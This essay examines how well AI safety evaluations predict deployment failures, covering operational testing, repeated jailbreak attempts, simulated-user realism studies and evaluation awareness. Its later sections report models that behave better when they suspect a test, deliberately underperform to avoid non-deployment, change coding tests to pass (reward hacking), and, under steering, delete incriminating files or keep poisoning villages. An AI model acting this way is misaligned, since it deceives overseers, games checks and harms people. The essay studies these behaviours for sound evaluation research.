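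With OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, testers don't need to name the kinds of conversation or estimate how common each one is. Williams and colleagues replayed a uniform sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next response, so each kind appeared roughly as often as it had in past use. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in most categories of disallowed content, though not all. The sample still reflects past use, and the earlier replies come from an older model, so the user can't react to the new one.

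### Hunting for bugs or sampling from use

Software engineers argued over the same problem decades before chatbots. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) contrast debug testing, in which the tester looks for bugs where they expect to find them, with operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs at random from the expected pattern of use and waits for failures. Their formula for a program's failure probability is the one above, with each input treated as a separate kind. Each *f* is 0 or 1 because the programs they consider always give the same output for the same input.

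Followers of a development method called Cleanroom generally did no debug testing, arguing that operational testing finds failures in proportion to how often users will meet them. One critic wrote that the practice led to false confidence, and experienced developers of flight-control software were alarmed at the idea of giving up debug testing. Frankl and colleagues set out to calculate which approach leaves a program more reliable once the bugs it finds have been fixed.

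Suppose a program has a single bug. Let *q* be the chance that the bug causes a failure in one ordinary use, and *d* the chance that one debug test triggers it. After *T* tests, the expected failure probability is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ for debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ for operational testing. Debug testing gives the lower probability whenever *d* is larger than *q*, that is, when a test chosen by the tester is more likely to trigger the bug than an ordinary use is. If debug tests cost more to run, *d* must exceed *q* by enough to make up for running fewer tests on the same budget.

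When a program has many bugs, a test method that finds more of them is not necessarily better at making the program reliable. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding and fixing bugs that users would almost never have met. In one example, a program fails in 1.5% of uses. One large bug accounts for 1 percentage point and five small bugs for 0.1 each. Testers have six tests to get the rate down to 1%, which requires removing either the large bug or all five small ones. Operational testing has a 5.8% chance of reaching that goal. A debug tester with a 50% chance of hitting each small bug, 500 times the bug's rate in use, finds at least one bug 97% of the time but reaches the goal only 4.1% of the time.

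The large bug matters most in that example, and debug testing does well when it targets such a bug. In another example, one bug is ten times as common in use as each of 19 others, and the debug tests are good at finding it but very poor at finding the rest. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves an expected failure rate of 0.226%, against 0.250% for operational testing. The rates are equal at about 1,300 tests, and after 10,000 they are 0.19% for debug testing and 0.07% for operational testing. Debug testing removes the common bug sooner, but operational testing, which samples from use, gradually removes the others as well. Frankl and colleagues see such cases as a reason to combine the methods in different phases of a project.

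Software can have many bugs that few users ever encounter. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. For the same reason, finding and fixing many jailbreaks is weak evidence that users are encountering fewer failures.

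Operational testing has its own weakness, which is serious for released chatbots. When failures are already very rare, a sample of ordinary use contains hardly any, so the tester finds little to fix. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only debug testing then offers some hope of further improvement. Debug testing still can't show how reliable the program has become, and for extremely reliable programs, showing this would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

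Two of their assumptions fit language models badly. They assume that every fix removes the failures it targets and creates no new ones. Developers repair a language model largely by training it further, which can change its behaviour anywhere, and in the invented example the repair that produced the successor did harm elsewhere. That is a reason to check each repair against a sample of ordinary use, even if bug-hunting prompted it. They also ignore the consequences of a failure, although they note that the analysis could be applied separately to each level of severity. A developer could therefore estimate one rate for clumsy advice and another for encouraging suicide.

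### Why misuse needs different weights

The discussion so far assumes that users meet failures by accident, but someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent deliberately searches for an approach that works. In terms of the formula, an attacker puts the weight where the model is weakest, so the relevant figure is closer to the highest *f* the attacker can find than to the average. An adversarial test also weights prompts unevenly, so it represents an attacker far better than a sample of ordinary traffic does.

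Past traffic is also a poor guide to attackers because it records what people tried against earlier models. A trick that nobody used last month can become common within days once someone publishes it. Jailbreak attempts are not necessarily rare, either. Yu and colleagues cite a count that found well-known jailbreak patterns in 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat queries, or about 1%, though many people who make such attempts are not seeking anything very dangerous. A developer who gives an attack no weight until it becomes frequent will fix it only after it has done harm.

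Attackers can also repeat a request that the model has refused. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, points out that benchmarks usually run each prompt once or a few times, often with output randomness set to zero. A model that refuses in those runs but would occasionally comply in others gets the same score as a model that always refuses. Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial and estimates the chance of failure by running the same prompts many times. Models with similar scores after a few runs per prompt had quite different failure rates over many runs.

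*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 150 runs per prompt barely changed a Qwen model's share of unsafe responses, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe response at least once rose from 771 to 1,554, which the average rate doesn't show. For a user who asks once, 7.5% is the better guide to this set of prompts. A patient attacker has about twice as many prompts that can produce an unsafe response as the 5-run test revealed.

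If the hard conversations in the invented example are attacks, the successor is an improvement against them, though it is still worse for everyone else. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts succeeds against the original model 65% of the time and against the successor 40% of the time. With 50 attempts, the chances rise to over 99% and about 92%, so halving the failure rate per attempt does little to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

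A low failure rate in use is therefore not evidence of safety against misuse. Zhao distinguishes reliability, which concerns failures under stated conditions of use, from security, which concerns protection against threats, including people trying to cause failures. A security claim needs its own analysis of who might attack and how.

The adversarial score does not measure the risk of misuse either, because test conversations cannot show how many real attackers there will be. Yu and colleagues suggest reading benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment. This is wrong for average use, since the test in the example overstates the rate 5,000-fold. The lower-bound reading is more reasonable for a determined attacker, who can copy whatever worked in the test and may think of something better.

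## Do simulated users behave like real people?

A test with the right mix of conversations can still give the wrong failure rates, because an AI model wrote the user's side of each conversation. Real people may describe their problem badly, lose patience or leave out an important detail. If simulated users don't do these things, the target model has an easier task in the test than in deployment. Several research groups have checked whether simulated users behave like real people by giving both the same tasks.

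### People and simulators on the same customer-service tasks

τ-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents, models that can look up and change orders or flight bookings. An AI model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave that part to 451 people in the United States, who received written instructions about what the customer wanted and typed the messages themselves. Three people did each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

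An index from 0 to 100 measures how similar simulated customers are to real ones. It is the average of six parts. Four concern behaviour: how users write, how much information they give and when, how they handle clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares the ratings the two groups give the agent afterwards.

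For the behavioural parts, a program counts features such as polite words. If *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the human one, the similarity on that feature is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

The score is 100 when the figures are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. GPT-4o's results on four of the features are below.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
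|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite word | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the whole index. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, which is the realistic ceiling because people also differ from one another. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7.

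The gap was widest in writing style, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator scored above 60.8. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only those, and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer with the same agent, answered in complete, courteous sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

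The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one, so simulated customers usually made it look more capable than it was. It did worse with four models fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions.

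"Success" here means passing the benchmark's automatic check, but the participants considered 70.6% of the official failures to be successes. They were also playing a part rather than trying to get their own money back. The researchers kept only conversations that GPT-5 judged to be competent role-play, which may have removed some of the least cooperative people.

The index also gives writing style as much weight as the agent's success rate, although testers want to predict success. To compare success rates, the researchers sort tasks into five bands of difficulty and average the gap between simulated and human results across the bands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its average gap was 8.1 percentage points, the same as when human results are compared with other human results. GPT-5.1 scored higher on the index, at 73.5, but had a gap of 17.2 points. Evidently, a simulator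 can write very unlike a person and still give a fair estimate of the agent's success rate.

Tests with simulated users can also underestimate an agent's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each level was the number of times GPT-4o succeeded in five runs as both agent and customer, so the choice of tasks fixed the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

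Chance may explain part of the first result, since a task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time. It explains the second less well, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, and luck in five runs should have made moderately hard tasks look harder than they were rather than easier.

The average gap between simulated and human results was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), and the agent also succeeded less often with the first group. The size of the gap also depended on the simulator. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who upgrades the simulator between two releases could mistake such an increase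 for an improvement in the product.

### Simulated users as a substitute for human ratings

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine AI assistants. In each one, a participant worked with one assistant, either to learn how to solve a maths problem or to write a document such as an email or a blog post. The participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played each participant in a new conversation with the same assistant, and an AI grader rated that conversation.

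A simulator given only the task wrote long, polite messages. In tutoring, they averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for real people. Dou and colleagues therefore gave the simulator a profile of the person it was replacing. The profile could cover what the person knew about the maths, what they wanted from the document and how they wrote, with more than 25 attributes for writing style alone.

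They compared the two sets of ratings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when both rank things in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Their main measure used 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's conversations at one level of difficulty. The profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Each simulated conversation cost about $0.09 in tutoring and $0.10 in document writing, compared with $5.33 and $6.50 for people. These savings apply once the simulator works. The experiments, which tried many versions, cost about $50,000 in model calls and $10,000 in human labour.

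The correlation depends heavily on what the tester compares.

| Unit compared | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Groups of conversations (27) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Assistants (9) | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The simulator was poor at predicting how an individual conversation would go (top row). The tutoring figures rise because averaging removes much of the noise in individual conversations. The figure at the bottom right is low, but participants had rated seven of the nine writing assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was little difference to rank them by. The ordinary linear correlation was 0.93, though this mostly reflects the two clearly weaker assistants.

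A developer testing an unreleased model would have a harder job than Dou and colleagues did. They extracted each person's profile, including how the person expressed frustration or confidence, from the same conversation that the simulator would re-enact. Some of that frustration or confidence was probably a response to how well the assistant had done. They also chose the best of about ten simulator designs using the same human ratings that they report agreement with, which tends to overstate the chosen design's agreement. They then ranked 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, but they have no human ratings of the newer ones to check the ranking against.

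### Why both results can be right

Zhou and colleagues ask whether simulated customers act like people and whether an agent succeeds equally often with both. Dou and colleagues mainly ask whether simulated and real users would rank assistants in the same order. Simulated users who flattered every assistant equally would not match real people's behaviour, but they would still rank the assistants in the same order. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with 451 people can't show how well simulators rank agents, because all the participants used the same agent.

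Writing like a real person may also matter less than it appears to. Dou and colleagues found that describing a person's writing style to the simulator hardly improved its agreement with human ratings of tutors. It helped most to describe how the person interacted, such as how thoroughly they answered and how often they asked for an explanation. The researchers also note that messages more like the real ones did not always produce better agreement. The effect on agreement is a separate question from whether a model notices that simulated messages are artificial and behaves differently as a result.

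The other difference is the profiles. Zhou and colleagues tried a similar-sounding remedy, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. In a trial on 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial tested only one prompt on one model, but it suggests that a general description of human behaviour is a poor substitute for details about particular people.

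Some evidence supports using simulated users to rank models, at least in tutoring and when the models differ clearly. The evidence for using them to estimate failure rates is much weaker.

### Comparing whole sets of conversations

Testers often check a simulator by asking people or an AI grader whether a conversation looks real. If all 100 simulated users in a test thanked the chatbot after every response, a judge reading the conversations one at a time might pass them all, because some real people do that. The fault is visible only in the whole set, which has no users who say nothing, complain or simply ask again. The index Zhou and colleagues use has a milder form of the same weakness, because it compares averages, and a simulator could match an average without matching the spread.

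*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces realsim, a framework for comparing whole distributions of real and simulated user behaviour. The researchers took about 1,000 real conversations from public collections, covering 16 subjects from travel planning to mental health, and summarised each user's goal. They then gave the same goals to seven user simulators, which held conversations with GPT-4o mini. They labelled both sets of conversations on eight dimensions: the user's intent, feedback, emotion, knowledge, personal disclosures, message length, language and mistakes.

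Real users wrote 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when playing "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona tailored to the task. Most simulated users also gave much more praise and revealed more about themselves. For the set of simulated feedback labels to match the real one, 45% of the labels would have to change for GPT-4o mini and 7% for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages.

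The tailored personas made personal disclosure less realistic for every model tested. GPT-5.2's distance from real users on that dimension rose from 58 to 92. The personas were invented to suit the task, unlike the profiles in SimulatorArena, and the models seem to have mentioned the invented details whether or not a real person would have.

UserLM had an advantage because part of its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations. In the customer-service comparison, it scored 62.0 compared with GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the agent. Testers therefore need to recheck a simulator validated on one kind of conversation before using it for another.

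Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic because these users are easier to deal with than real people. This is plausible and agrees with the τ-bench results, but Liu and colleagues compared the users' behaviour and did not grade the chatbot's responses.

### Simulated patients and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study, provides the best test of simulated users in a high-stakes setting. Its 1,298 UK participants were given descriptions of everyday medical situations, ten in all, and had to say what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they suspected. Some consulted GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

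When given the full description directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in under 44.2%, no better than the control group. When GPT-4o played the patient instead, in ten runs of each scenario with each model, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right care in 57.3%. A test based on these simulated patients would therefore have missed much of real users' failure.

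The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right care or none did, so running a scenario ten times gave the researchers little more information than running it once.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simulated patients and people did well on the same scenarios. For each model, they fitted a line through the results for the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, people also did 10 points better. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which indicates little or no relationship for the latter.

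Simulated patients can rank scenarios correctly even when the slope is shallow. If they score 0% on one scenario and 100% on another, and people score 30% and 60%, the slope is 0.3 but the order is right. The results for choosing care may therefore contain some useful information about which scenarios are hard, though ten scenarios are too few to be sure. The same argument doesn't apply to the results for conditions.

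Part of the failure came from what people did with the advice, which a test that grades only the model's responses would not count. But the responses were also worse when the model was talking to real people. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole description and in 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

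The researchers told the simulated patient to use lay language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms. They did not tell it to forget or leave out any of its symptoms, so a better simulator might have predicted more. The models date from 2024, and the participants were not actually ill. The study is still the clearest evidence that a simulated user can fail to predict which situations will go wrong with real people, and the researchers had followed what they considered the best existing method for simulating patients.

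### Users in distress and hostile users

All these comparisons involve people who want help finishing a task. Safety tests more often involve users who are in crisis, angry, or trying to justify harming others. For these users, researchers have mostly relied on clinicians' opinions instead of comparing simulated conversations with real ones.

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a study of VERA-MH by the company Spring Health, six of the company's licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians largely agreed on whether the chatbot had behaved safely (0.77 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance), and the AI grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians had mixed opinions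 on whether the simulated users were realistic and whether they conveyed the levels of risk and openness specified in their profiles. The study therefore supports VERA-MH's grader better than its simulated users. If a user meant to be at high risk doesn't seem to be, the grader may correctly approve a response that would have been inadequate for someone at high risk.

A later paper on the same test, *VERA-MH* (2026), warns against relying on the realism ratings at all. Clinicians have no agreed standard of realism to apply, and the conversations they know best are therapy sessions, where people talk differently from how they type to a chatbot.

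Other ratings are somewhat better but have the same problem. In *TalkDep* (2025), two clinical psychologists gave 12 simulated people with depression an average of 3.92 out of 5, with slightly lower marks for symptoms than for language. Raters in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) also placed simulated patients above the midpoint of the scale, though they disagreed about how natural the language was. That study also found that traits such as the intensity of craving closely matched the assigned profiles, which shows that the simulator can follow its profile but not that a person with those traits would write the same messages.

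*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests how models respond to delusions and distress. Its simulated users have a firmer basis because their 30 personas draw on 40 documented cases. Clinically trained raters confirmed that these simulated users express distress and delusional beliefs as intended. However, the paper describes their messages as stylised compared with real chat logs, and its three patterns of worsening distress as deliberate simplifications.

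There is even less evidence about hostile users. Deng and colleagues made their simulated users escalate on a timetable because in early trials some turned hostile at once and others stayed emotionally flat. They had people check that the personas fitted the written dialogues they were drawn from, but did not compare the resulting conversations with those of real angry users.

Simulated customers make an agent look better, but this finding may not apply to simulated hostile users or people in crisis. A simulated user told to press for something harmful may be more persistent than almost any real person, which would make the model look worse. A simulated person in crisis may make it look better by stating their distress more openly than a real person would, which would make the risk easier to recognise. Most of the simulators in realsim were more open in this way about personal details. Checking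 this would require a comparison like realsim's that uses real conversations with people in distress. The realsim dataset has 62 conversations about mental health, and it is a poor sample of hostile users because Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat.

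## Does a model behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested?

The target model may be able to tell that it is being tested if the simulated user's messages don't read like a person's. If the model is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in deployment, even if the test covers the right situations in the right proportions.

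Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model to pick out test transcripts, or by checking whether the model mentions a test unprompted in its reasoning. A model could remark on every test and still respond exactly as it would to a real user. Recognising a test biases the score only if it changes how the model behaves, and that change is much harder to measure.

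The size of the bias depends on how much more suspicion tests arouse than real use does, and on what suspicion does to behaviour. Let *T* be the share of test conversations in which the model suspects a test, and *U* the share of comparable real conversations in which it does. Let *s* be its failure rate when it is suspicious and *n* its failure rate when it is not. Then:

failure rate in the test − failure rate in use = (*T* − *U*) × (*s* − *n*)

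In an invented example, a model suspects a test in 80% of test conversations but in only 1% of comparable real ones. It fails in 2% of the conversations where it suspects a test and in 6% of the others. Its failure rate is therefore 2.8% in testing and about 6% in real use. The two rates would match if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion did not affect its behaviour.

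### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from production traffic. They also used an AI monitor to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model will deceive, sabotage or cheat. They used another monitor to look for a broader habit called metagaming.

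In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) applies the word to a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its work, when the task's scenario doesn't mention this. For example, a model may reason about whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut it took in a coding task. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is being tested, and it can be wrong about the grading criteria.

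| Measure of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The range in the top row also covers the study's coding and mathematics tests. In deployment simulation, where the new model continues real past conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

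The near-perfect detection may not carry over to tests with simulated users. The copy of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The tests did not include OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm. The copy also had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer, and a target model has neither at the start of a conversation.

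Williams and colleagues also had monitors judge whether awareness had influenced the model's decisions. The monitors saw this influence more often in alignment tests than in deployment simulation. This method comes closer to measuring bias, but it relies on the reasons a model writes down, which may not be the ones that determined its response.

Models can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the internal workings of six models with published weights. A model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, in which researchers can search for a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases that goes with a concept. Heidari and colleagues derived a direction for each model from 16 pairs of prompts, along the lines of "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking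 to an AI evaluator". They then used it to score real prompts from WildChat and prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best point in each model, a random real prompt scored as more like real use than a random benchmark prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The prompts that looked most like tests along the internal direction were not reliably the ones where the model mentioned a test, and for most of the models a random direction matched the mentions about as well. Counting mentions may therefore miss much of what a model can distinguish, or the internal direction may pick up something other than recognition of a test.

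Counts of how often a model mentions tests can disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's safety documentation, reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent models. Petri's data suggested the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri's result was wrong.

### Awareness can go with worse behaviour

OpenAI's account of how metagaming developed in o3, a reasoning model, suggests that a model doesn't always behave better when it suspects a test. During one stretch of training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming in general also rose, but in many of the tests misaligned actions, such as lying or cheating, remained common or became more common.

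During the later stages of o3's training, up to its release, metagaming and misaligned actions became less common in one test and more common in another. In the first test, the model records measurements that exceed a limit and has a motive to falsify them. Metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or just stopped writing its metagaming down. In the second test, the model finds out that a high score on a set of questions will have consequences it may want to avoid, such as not being deployed. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions, which in this test are deliberately poor answers, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

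These changes happened over the course of training, so they don't prove that metagaming caused the behaviour, but they show why the sign of *s* − *n* is an open question. A model may conclude that a test rewards obedience and comply with a harmful instruction it would otherwise refuse, so it would look worse in the test than it is in use.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

To measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers need to change the suspicion and keep the rest of the test the same. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to do this by altering the model's internal activity. The researchers collected directions in that activity that were related to tests. Some came from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as one saying that the assistant was being tested through a simulated conversation and one saying that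 it was having a conversation with a user. Others were features, which are parts of the internal activity that an automated method had separated out, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content. The researchers then inhibited one direction at a time by pushing the internal activity the opposite way while the model wrote its response.

They tried this on staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor.

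| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, after inhibition | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8–9% rate is the highest for any direction. Inhibiting most directions produced rates between 1% and 5% or had no effect, and with 50 or 100 prompts, the smaller effects are one or a few transcripts. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the model would fail at most 9% of the time in the first set of scenarios if it did not suspect a test. The true rate could be higher if inhibition left some suspicion in place, or lower if it changed something else that kept the model from misbehaving.

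Anthropic also inhibited these directions in 50 automated multi-turn audits similar to Petri's. For several directions, this reduced mentions of testing and raised the grader's scores for concerning behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced, but none raised the scores above those of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. Adversarial simulated users try to produce this kind of failure, so the audits are the part of the experiment most relevant to simulated adversarial tests.

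In one audit, the model being tested managed mines whose toxic runoff sometimes reached villages downstream. The unaltered model called the scenario a test and refused to take part. With its internal feature for fake or suspicious content inhibited, it kept up production after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

### What else the intervention changes

Changing a model's internal numbers can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some strengths. Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts and repeated the experiment on the staged scenarios with ten random features, which reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that general damage does not fully explain the results. However, Anthropic matched the strength of the random features only to that of the other features, so the control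 provides weaker evidence about the directions from contrasting sentences, whose strength varied.

Subtler damage to the model is harder to rule out. In one scenario, inhibiting a direction of the latter kind led the model to delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when the system would not log the deletion. The unaltered model had refused without mentioning a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the refusal. But the altered model also wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic considers unusual for misaligned behaviour of this sort. The intervention may have removed the model's suspicion of a test, or made the model worse at thinking through what it was doing.

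A direction could also combine recognition of tests with something else, such as ethical caution. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the sentences and features it used don't refer to good or bad behaviour, but it cannot rule it out. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS-20b, a model with published weights, strengthening features related to sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. This gives some reason for concern, because strengthening one concept can evidently change another, though the experiment measured awareness and not misbehaviour.

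Even if the intervention removes only suspicion, it makes the model more credulous than it would be in deployment. Real users who want help with fraud may also write things that look fake or suspicious, and a model that notices this is harder to fool. Anthropic's later experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 had this problem. According to passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting the feature modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects in other tests. The model could be more likely to assist misuse in deployment than it is in the tests. Alternatively, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users.

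Evidence from unaltered transcripts is weaker but avoids these problems. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the test-related features predicted slightly better than chance which of these responses were misaligned. The earlier version also misbehaved more than the final one when those features were inhibited, so Anthropic infers that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. The effect of recognising a test doesn't have to involve deception either, since a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

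After testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested, Fortune (2025) reported. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often recognised these scenarios as tests and that it doesn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models do, but that awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

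### Making Petri's conversations more realistic

The other approach is to make the test harder to recognise without changing the model. With Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a realism classifier, an AI model that checks each message from the simulated user and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions, for example by adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the revised seeds alone cut mentions of testing by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%.

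After the tests were made more realistic, most of the ten target models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took less unprompted initiative but, judging by the transcripts, they seem to have overlooked opportunities that had become less prominent. The added realism therefore changed the difficulty of the test as well as the models' suspicion that they were being tested, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in the score.

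Some suspicion comes from the task itself, and a tester can't remove it without changing what the test measures. A model that receives secret files and a reason to leak them has grounds for suspicion even if the messages sound natural. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that such suspicion needn't spoil a test. If the same tasks occur in deployment, they should arouse similar suspicion there. *T* and *U* in the formula are then equal, and the test is unbiased even if suspicion has a large effect on behaviour.

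Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism with a win rate. An AI grader compares a Petri transcript with a real one and picks the one that looks more like real use. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader picks the Petri transcript, so 0% means that it always spots the test and 50% is what it would get by guessing.

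Kissane and colleagues applied this to audits in which a coding agent had to fix a bug and get a failing test to pass. (Here a "test" is code that checks whether a program works.) One of the checks was impossible to satisfy, and the simulated user had told the agent not to change the tests. An agent that changed them anyway was reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success. When they replaced invented system prompts, tool definitions and codebases with real ones, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking by the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not change significantly. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 it rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large.

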